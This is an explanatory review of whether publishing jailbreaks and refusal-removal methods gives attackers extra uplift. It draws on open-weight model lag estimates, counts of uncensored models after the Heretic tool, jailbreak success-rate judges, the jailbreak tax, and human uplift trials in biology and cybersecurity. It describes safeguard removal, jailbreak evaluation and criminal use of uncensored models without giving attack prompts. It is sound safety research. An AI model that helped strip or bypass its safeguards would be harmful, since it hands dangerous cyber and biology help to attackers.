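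For some tasks, open-weight models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but CAISI found that it never refused in ten test tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them. An attacker wouldn't need an uncensored model for the prompts that an open-weight model already answers. However, SecureBio measured only whether the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

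### Who can run the model, and from when?

Few people own data-centre processors like those CAISI rented to run GLM-5.2, but paying to use a large open-weight model can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at attacking a simulated corporate network costs about $85 with the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

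Those are prices for using a model through its developer's own service. Someone who wants a private, uncensored copy must also buy or rent the hardware to run it, and a home computer can run only smaller models. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. An attacker using a home computer may therefore be up to a year behind the best hosted models, while one who rents a server is only a few months behind.

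The date the weights become public matters because companies often offer a model as a service first. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher publishing a jailbreak during those two weeks could not have counted GLM-5.3 in the public baseline. When a company announces that it will publish weights, researchers have reason to expect the marginal uplift from a jailbreak to shrink soon, and perhaps reason to wait before publishing one.

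### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall estimate, based on how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Between January and May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months.

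The lag seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gave that figure for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity score. The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a hosted model from June. Its weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months for attackers who need them. AISI thinks the lag has broadly held since July.

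There is no equally good figure for biology. SecureBio puts closed models around four months ahead of open ones, but that estimate seems to refer to their capabilities in general.

The lag has changed only moderately, but open-weight models have improved enormously since the gpt-oss study. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack that no model from before 2026 had managed, in one attempt out of ten. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. This ability is directly useful to criminals. Public models are therefore much more capable than when OpenAI judged that gpt-oss added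 little risk, which considerably strengthens the "already public" argument about publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model from 2025.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. AISI's estimates of the lag may be slightly too long, because its testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

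The same lag in months can also mean a small or a large gap in capability. In spring 2026, the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. An attacker who is three months behind misses very little when progress is slow, but may lack the ability they need just after such a jump.

### Attacks that also work on hosted models

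A published jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model gives attackers almost nothing, since they could remove the model's safeguards instead. But the same prompts may also work on a stronger hosted model, in which case publishing them gives attackers access to abilities that no public model has. Equivalence should therefore be judged by comparing the best public model with the strongest model the attack works on, which may not be the one the researcher studied.

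In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used the weights of open models to find text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same text also got past the refusals of far more capable hosted models, including those behind ChatGPT, although it rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The open models of that time were clearly not equivalent to GPT-4, yet having their weights helped the researchers attack it.

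Dombrowski and colleagues note that many prompt-based attacks apply to both open and closed models. Publishing a jailbreak might therefore endanger hosted models, while publishing a method for removing safeguards doesn't directly endanger them. It is hard to predict whether a particular jailbreak will work on another model. The title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* indicates that it may fail even on a model trained in the same way.

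Hosted models also have defences that a downloaded copy lacks. Over three months in 2026, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rise by almost 30% after Google added a check in the service around the model. A jailbreak developed on downloaded weights hasn't been tested against a check like that, so its success on an open-weight model is weak evidence that it will work on a hosted one. It is still enough reason to try the attack on the leading hosted models before publishing. If the attack works on one of them, researchers should tell that model's developer before they publish. If it works on none, the "already public" argument is stronger, at least until the next models come out.

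## Do easier methods change what people do once the weights are public?

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published a simple way to remove a model's refusals and predicted that it would not substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models. In November 2025 a programmer released a free tool that uses the same family of methods and needs only one command. Several groups counted uncensored models over this period, and their counts provide some evidence of what people did when safeguards became easier to remove.

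### What Arditi and colleagues expected

Their main reason was that people could already fine-tune refusals away, so a simpler method, costing under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, would make removing them only a little easier. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, mentions another team that had fine-tuned most of the safeguards out of a model of that size for under $200. Anyone who can run such a large model can probably afford $200, so the lower cost can't have mattered much, though the savings in effort and skill may have mattered more.

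Arditi and colleagues also thought publication would do some good. They wrote that the models of 2024 might pose little risk of misuse, but models were improving fast, and they wanted scientists to agree on how weak the safeguards were in time to inform policy. That is a fair reason to publish, but the fast improvement also makes the prediction less reliable, because the method would still be available when more capable models arrived.

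For the first year, the prediction looks about right. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for uncensored models up to July 2025. By then, the code from the 2024 paper and at least six scripts for the same purpose were public. Yet only 548 of the models they found were made with these methods, which hobbyists call abliteration, while 1,620 were made by training or fine-tuning. The main advantage of the newer methods was that they were easier. They don't seem to have worked any better: in tests on a small sample, the abliterated models answered 68% of harmful requests without refusing and the fine-tuned ones 78%.

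### A tool that needs one command

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic made it easier to remove a model's guardrails. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, as saying that this used to take a senior employee at a leading lab and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He exaggerates how hard it used to be, since hobbyists had been uncensoring models for years, but they did need to understand roughly what they were doing.

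The best measurements of what happened next come from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for terms that people use to advertise uncensored models, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people share a model's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, whose producers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies, which other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

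People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. These seem to be running totals, which can only go up, but the rate of new producers also rose, from about 29 a month to about 92. About half of the people who used Heretic stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. One account applied Heretic to 72 model families in 79 days.

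### How much of the rise did the tool cause?

These figures compare the months before a release with the months after it, with no control group of similar people who didn't have the tool. Anything else that changed in late 2025 could have contributed to the difference.

New base models are the most obvious candidate. Sokhansanj found that jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow major releases, such as Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first models that autumn. Developers kept releasing good models during the Heretic period too, and open-weight models were catching up with closed ones, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This gave people better models to uncensor and more reason to do it.

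The figures from 10a Labs also suggest that Heretic was not the only cause. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the four and a half months, roughly 183 of the 338 models a month came from Heretic. The other 155 are still well above the old average of 89. Some of them may be unlabelled Heretic models, since more than a third of all the originals don't identify the tool behind them. The old average may also be too low a baseline, because it covers nearly two years and production might have been growing. In November 2025 people published about 106 originals without Heretic.

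Other evidence suggests the tool mattered more. Sokhansanj, whose data end in early September 2025, noticed that growth had recently slowed, apparently because fewer notable base models were coming out. A steady upward trend is therefore a poor explanation for a sudden jump two months later. Some of Heretic's users, though, would have made an uncensored model by another method without it, so the 183 a month are not all extra. Heretic probably caused a large part of the rise, but we can't tell from the data whether it caused half or nearly all of it.

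Comparing model designs that the tool could handle with designs it could not would come closer to an answer. It would also help to know how many days pass between a new model's release and its first uncensored version, before and after Heretic came out. For someone planning to misuse a new model, that delay matters more than the total number of uncensored models.

The sorting by GPT-5 is another weakness, because 10a Labs ran it once, had no human check the results, and did not measure how often it was wrong. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether replies complied with harmful requests, and it agreed with a human on 99.7% of 300 replies. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 had the full reply to judge in that task, whereas a repository's description may contain little information about what its owner did to the model.

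Errors could have produced the jump in November 2025 only if they changed when Heretic arrived. For example, if people often put Heretic's name on the models they make with it, a keyword search would find a larger share of these models than of earlier ones, and some of the rise would come from better labelling.

### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies found far more uncensored models than 10a Labs did, mostly because they counted different things.

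| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggest weakened safeguards, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models, without copies | 3,471 |

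About three-quarters of the models in the count by Lin and colleagues are compressed copies. The most downloaded one, an early Mistral model with nearly 20 million downloads, had no safeguards when its developer released it, so nobody needed a method for removing them. With compressed copies and models like this one included, the number of new models a month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, before Heretic existed. An easy tool may speed up growth, but the number was already rising quickly without one.

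Models labeled "uncensored" can still refuse requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe prompts and found that they complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

More importantly, all these studies count models, but ten uncensored versions of the same model are little more useful to an attacker than one. What attackers can do depends on the best uncensored model they can run. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards but is far below that of the leading open-weight models. Four times as many models a month could therefore barely change what attackers can do, or change it considerably if the extra ones include powerful models that nobody would otherwise have uncensored.

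### What people build with uncensored models

Applications are closer to actual use. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool Heretic came out, so Heretic can't have started the acceleration.

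The researchers connect this growth with Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models on one's own computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One older family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it. Developers seem to have chosen models that were easy to install, paying little attention to how many others existed. There is no control group here either, so applications built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as quickly during 2025.

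10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader class of content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, although many of the ambiguous ones were general chatbots or tools for processing documents.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 such applications by hand, and the reviewers judged only 14 (about 6%) malicious. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the study labels "NSFW" (not safe for work), which covers sexual material but also, for example, a chatbot that imitates Hitler. None of the 14 was for hacking or writing malware, and most of the 229 had benign purposes. The two studies used different searches, dates and definitions, so the lower figure doesn't prove that GPT-5 labeled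 too many applications malicious, but it does mean that 25% isn't a settled measure of bad intent.

Even an application designed for crime may have no criminal users. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Some are probably abandoned weekend projects. 10a Labs found nine dedicated malware generators, but counting applications doesn't measure whether any of them produced working malware.

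### What do offenders use?

There is little direct evidence about offenders, because no company can monitor a model that runs on someone's own computer. Investigators also struggle to tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was used. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos describes one case in which it could prove AI use only because the attackers' development software was still on a device it could examine.

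Offenders at least discuss uncensored models. Among 16,106 listings from three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 that concerned such models. Twenty were advertisements for applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative from freely available models. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues build on examined 212 malicious services and found that they used both jailbreak prompts and uncensored models.

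WYSU reports that someone on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. This comes close to linking a published research method to a would-be offender, but only through the programmer who built the tool and the forum member who recommended it. There is also no evidence that any scam calls followed. In another case, someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The claim may be false, and even if it is true, it doesn't show whether the model told them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

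Offenders also use hosted models, which is hard to explain with the "already public" argument. If uncensored models were just as good for everyone, people planning a crime would have little reason to use a service that can monitor them and close their accounts. But Anthropic has found attackers using its models, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of the company's findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Some had little skill of their own and, with AI's help, worked at the level of far more capable attackers. They may have wanted a stronger model, or one they did not have to install. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, however, and the law firm points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being monitored.

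In the most recent government evidence, from November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used ready-made software that directs AI agents through an attack. The software was originally meant to let organisations test their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

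The NCSC's findings don't distinguish uncensored models from ordinary ones, and for this kind of work the difference may be small. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, even with its safeguards intact, so these attackers may not have needed a jailbreak or an uncensored model. They did use a set of published attack tools, which came from conventional security testing and not from research on refusals.

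The timing also suggests that Heretic had little effect on cybercrime by itself. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June 2026, but attacks had still not risen comparably by 22 September, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Heretic had been available for about ten months by then. This is weak evidence because investigators often can't tell when attackers use AI, and it has no bearing on crimes such as fraud or the sexual exploitation of children. Still, attacks rose noticeably only when people had both convenient software for running whole attacks and capable open models to use with it.

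### When convenience counts as uplift

The NCSC says the attack software gives the typical attacker "no new capability" and exploits only familiar weaknesses, yet it also calls the software "an uplift in capability". These descriptions can both be right, because automation can make a known attack practical on a larger scale. A burglar could try every door handle in a town, but won't, because it would take weeks. With a machine that tried them all overnight, the burglar would break into more houses using the same method. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

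A researcher can't show that a publication is harmless just by showing that attackers could already do the same thing with more trouble. Some people could have learned a harder method but never would have bothered. For them, an easier method raises a1, the term in the added uplift formula for the chance that someone has a usable technique after publication. An easier method may also lead people who already had a technique to make more attempts. The formula counts people, not attempts, so it will tend to underestimate the effect of convenience.

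But making a step easier only matters much if that step was holding people back. Safeguard removal is unusual because one person can do it for everybody. By the time Heretic appeared, most people who could have used it could also have downloaded an uncensored model, so the tool saved them little effort. Getting a model to run was probably the greater obstacle for many of them, which would explain why applications multiplied when Ollama made running one easier.

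That obstacle is still shrinking. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to Telegram, where people can message an uncensored model like any other contact. Venice.ai sells online access to several uncensored models, including one made with Heretic. Customers need no hardware of their own, and one of its models costs 20 cents per million input tokens (several hundred thousand words).

Arditi and colleagues' prediction therefore held up better on risk than on how far the bar would fall. Their paper may have lowered the bar only marginally, but Heretic lowered it a good deal further for people who make uncensored models. Researchers who publish a method can't know who will turn it into a tool, but they can ask how much work that would take. There is no good evidence that the extra uncensored models have led to more harm. If their prediction about risk has held, the reason may be one they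 didn't give. They pointed out that people could already fine-tune the refusals away, but most people never had to, because someone else had uploaded a model with the refusals removed.

An easier removal method would matter more when no finished uncensored model is available, such as just after the release of a powerful new model, or if Hugging Face and similar sites began to take uncensored models down. Removing only the originals would achieve little at present, because other people have repackaged each one 2.4 times on average and many of the copies are on separate accounts or sites. If the sites removed the copies as well, a tool that can recreate any of them with one command would become far more valuable. WYSU reports that Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case that happens.

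## Does a model that stops refusing help anyone do harm?

Counts of uncensored models and most papers on jailbreaks rely on whether a model refuses. But a model that agrees to answer a dangerous question may get the answer wrong, and someone who has the right answer may be unable to use it. Researchers therefore have three separate things to measure: whether the model refuses, whether its answers are correct and usable, and whether people achieve more with it than without it.

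These measurements need different kinds of evidence. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, says that claims about the content of answers need a qualified checker, and that its own tests can't support claims about what people can do. Even so, it uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark scores, with no people involved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how a study worked, what it estimated, or the direction of the effect. Readers who see that an attack gives "uplift" need to check which of the three things the researchers measured.

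### How attack success rates are worked out

A refusal rate is the share of requests a model refuses. An attack success rate is the share of requests that get a reply a judge, usually a program, counts as complying. Suppose a model under attack receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 10, gives vague or irrelevant replies to 30 and answers 60. The refusal rate is 10%. The attack success rate is 60% if the judge counts only answers, but 90% if it counts everything that isn't a refusal.

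Many early studies counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, using a program that searched each reply for stock apologies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can mislead. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent.

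They built a test called StrongREJECT, with 313 requests that the leading models of the time all refused. A language model judges each reply by this formula:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the test converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful.

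To check the StrongREJECT judge, five people rated 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.484 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's averaged 0.012 above them. Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks, and most scored far lower than their inventors had reported.

The number of attempts matters too. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, but trying all 37 jailbreaks on each request and keeping the best reply would have raised the score to 0.95. To do that, an attacker would have to recognise which reply was best.

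Judges have improved since 2024, but they still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on replies that people had already labelled. One collection contains 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people had labelled only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. A judge that only looks for refusals would report a 100% success rate on the same replies.

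The widely used judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. It also missed about a quarter of the real successes, so its errors partly cancelled out, and by Mu's figures it would have reported a success rate of about 26%. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It counted only 3.9% of the failures as successes.

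However, agreement with human raters does not guarantee that a judgment is correct. Well-written but false laboratory instructions could convince both a language model and a human rater with no training in biology. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether jailbroken models answer correctly.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models less capable. They tested their 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an uncensored model that would have answered anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also added the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worst.

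Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, using versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had been made to refuse questions about mathematics or biology. It counted only the questions where the jailbreak worked, so refusals didn't count as wrong answers. The original 70-billion-parameter model got 93.9% of primary-school maths problems right. Under a jailbreak called PAIR, accuracy fell to about 8%, a loss of 91% of the original accuracy. Other attacks, including fine-tuning the refusals away, barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

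Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic is artificial, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safeguards Anthropic had built into Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, and the model refused about 93% of them. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether the strange wording alone confused the model. Some jailbreaks got answers to over 99% of the refused problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

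In 2025 an attacker could often get better answers from a downloaded model with its refusals removed than from an equally capable hosted model under a clumsy jailbreak, because such a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. This was a further reason to think that a published jailbreak gave attackers little extra help.

Lost accuracy is now a weaker reason to doubt that a jailbroken model can help someone do harm. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of harmless science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters on three models.

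Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from a more capable model, even when they increased its size from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Most attacks in the newer study encode the request, and weaker models often failed to decode it.

The 7.7% is an average over attacks that mostly fail against Anthropic's current filters, so it doesn't describe what a typical attacker gets today. The loss was also larger on questions that need several steps of reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. A jailbroken model may therefore answer single questions almost as well as before and still do badly at a long project. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. Researchers who want to publish a jailbreak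 shouldn't rely on it either, at least without testing the model and task in question.

### What a 90% success rate can mean

Suppose a researcher tries a jailbreak on 100 difficult questions and the model answers 90 of them. The researcher can truthfully report an attack success rate of 90%. If only 40% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets 36 correct answers. If an uncensored model already answers 35 of the 100 correctly, the jailbreak gives the attacker one more correct answer.

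An attack with the same 90% success rate can give the attacker a far larger gain if it also works on a stronger model. If that model gets 80% of its answers right, the attacker gets 72 correct answers out of 100, a gain of 37 percentage points over the public model. If a paper reports only the 90% success rate, readers can't tell how large the gain is.

A gain of one point is also too small to detect with 100 questions, because chance could easily move either score by several points. Measuring it reliably would take tens of thousands of questions. The researcher could say that the test found no clear difference, but not that the models are equivalent.

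The totals also don't show which questions each model gets right. If the 35 and the 36 are mostly the same questions, the jailbreak adds almost nothing. If they don't overlap at all, someone with both models could get 71 correct answers, provided they knew which model was right each time. An expert might manage that, but a novice probably could not, and would also have to deal with 54 wrong answers from the jailbroken model.

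### What people achieve with a model

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest human trial, in which developers compared their model Beam with the open-weight model Kimi K3 before releasing it. This is the kind of comparison needed to test the "already public" argument. A small number of novices used one model or the other to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Fewer of the plans made with Beam scored above zero, and the best of them scored lower than the best plan made with Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. The trial gives no sign that Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers, but a small trial on a single virus can't settle the question.

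Larger trials have compared language models with the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading hosted models, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants worked without guidance on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

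Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they usually got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

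So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the common view that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text.

A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, makes that explanation less convincing. It draws on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before they could assemble them. The original trial recorded 56 of the 77 people with AI as having asked for the right pieces, but many had also asked for wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models seems to have held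 many people back before their manual skills mattered, and newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They base this on their own years of laboratory work, not on a trial. Still, a poor result with mid-2025 models offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

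The effect of AI is much clearer on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with only the internet got about 5% right. Those who could also use several AI models got over 17%, which made them about three and a half times as accurate. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

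The advantage disappeared on a task where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. People without AI scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate that result, but it suggests that much of the advantage came from finding the right source.

About 90% of the participants who had AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Some of them may have had difficulty without showing it, and many of the questions were ordinary tests that a model has little reason to refuse. But if a hosted model answers a question without an attack, the baseline should include that answer, and a jailbreak adds nothing for that question.

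Earlier trials also found uplift on paper but did not find it in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4. A laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because finding information, planning an experiment and carrying it out are different abilities. Anterola and colleagues conclude that AI gives large uplift in information but low and uncertain uplift across the whole process of making a biological weapon.

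None of these trials gave one group a jailbroken hosted model and the other an uncensored one. When the control group has only the internet, the result includes everything a language model contributes. Attackers could already get much of that from public weights, so the result will usually overstate what a published jailbreak adds.

### The 1918 influenza study

In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues held an event where participants pretended to plan an attack with the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, the one Meta had released and one the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Meta's version usually refused to answer. The modified version gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining the virus. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more advanced models would spread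 enough knowledge for people to acquire such weapons.

The comparison between the two versions shows that the safeguards had worked and that fine-tuning removed them. It can't show whether the modified model helped anyone more than a search engine would have, because no group worked with web search alone. According to the paper, the information was available online and in scientific publications. Participants also lost considerable time to made-up facts in the model's answers. When participants got stuck, the researchers sometimes questioned the model themselves to see whether it could supply the missing information. This tested what someone who knew what to ask could learn from the model, but a novice might never have asked the same questions.

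Critics wanted a much stronger control group, one that could use textbooks, courses and ordinary chatbots as well as Google. The researchers replied that they had never claimed the information was impossible to get without the model. They thought a model could help people judge quickly whether an idea was feasible, and that this might lead more people to try. They were mainly concerned about future models, which would make fewer mistakes and might guide someone who didn't understand the science.

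That concern is reasonable, but an experiment on Llama 2 without a control group could neither confirm nor refute it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND ran an experiment that had one. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference. The models of 2025 did clearly better than the internet on the written problems that Zhang and colleagues set, so the prediction about future models looks partly right. However, the original study does not estimate how much Llama 2 added.

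### Testing an attack without making anything dangerous

Researchers can avoid producing harmful artefacts by testing on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as the maths problems and the harmless virus, but then they can't be sure the results carry over to harmful tasks. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak damages answers to harmful biology questions about as much as answers to harmless ones. A model may also answer ordinary biology questions well but dangerous ones badly, especially if its developer removed hazardous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It is also difficult to show that a harmless task is as hard as a dangerous one unless somebody has attempted the dangerous one.

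Harmless tasks often don't trigger the safeguards. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used were harmless enough for gpt-oss to answer willingly, though it scored zero on one because it refused. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by sending 25 harmful requests to test whether each jailbreak got past the filters, and separately using harmless questions to measure how much it reduced accuracy. Combining the two results still requires assuming that once a jailbreak gets past the filters, the model will answer a harmful question as well as a harmless one. They published the rates but not the full attack prompts.

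Public test questions let other researchers repeat an experiment, but the answers may already be easy to find. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well after an hour of searching, so that publishing a model's replies would not create a new hazard. StrongREJECT therefore can't measure marginal uplift, because even a jailbroken model with a perfect score gives help that an hour of searching would also provide. Public questions can also affect trials with human participants. Some participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found test questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early.

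If a study does need harmful requests, an automated judge can score each reply, and the researchers can keep the score and delete the text. That leaves no dangerous answers to steal or publish by mistake, but nobody can check the scoring later. Mu could compare six judges and find their errors only because earlier researchers had kept and shared replies with human labels. Deleting the text is safest when the judge has already proved reliable on similar replies, which is hardest to establish for specialised weapons questions.

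Researchers can instead restrict access to the replies and have a few qualified experts examine them. The experts can notice a subtle mistake that makes an answer useless, or a correct detail that an automated judge would miss. The researchers can then publish the ratings without the replies. Nikolić and colleagues also suggest that developers let researchers use versions of their models without safeguards to measure the jailbreak tax on genuinely harmful tasks.

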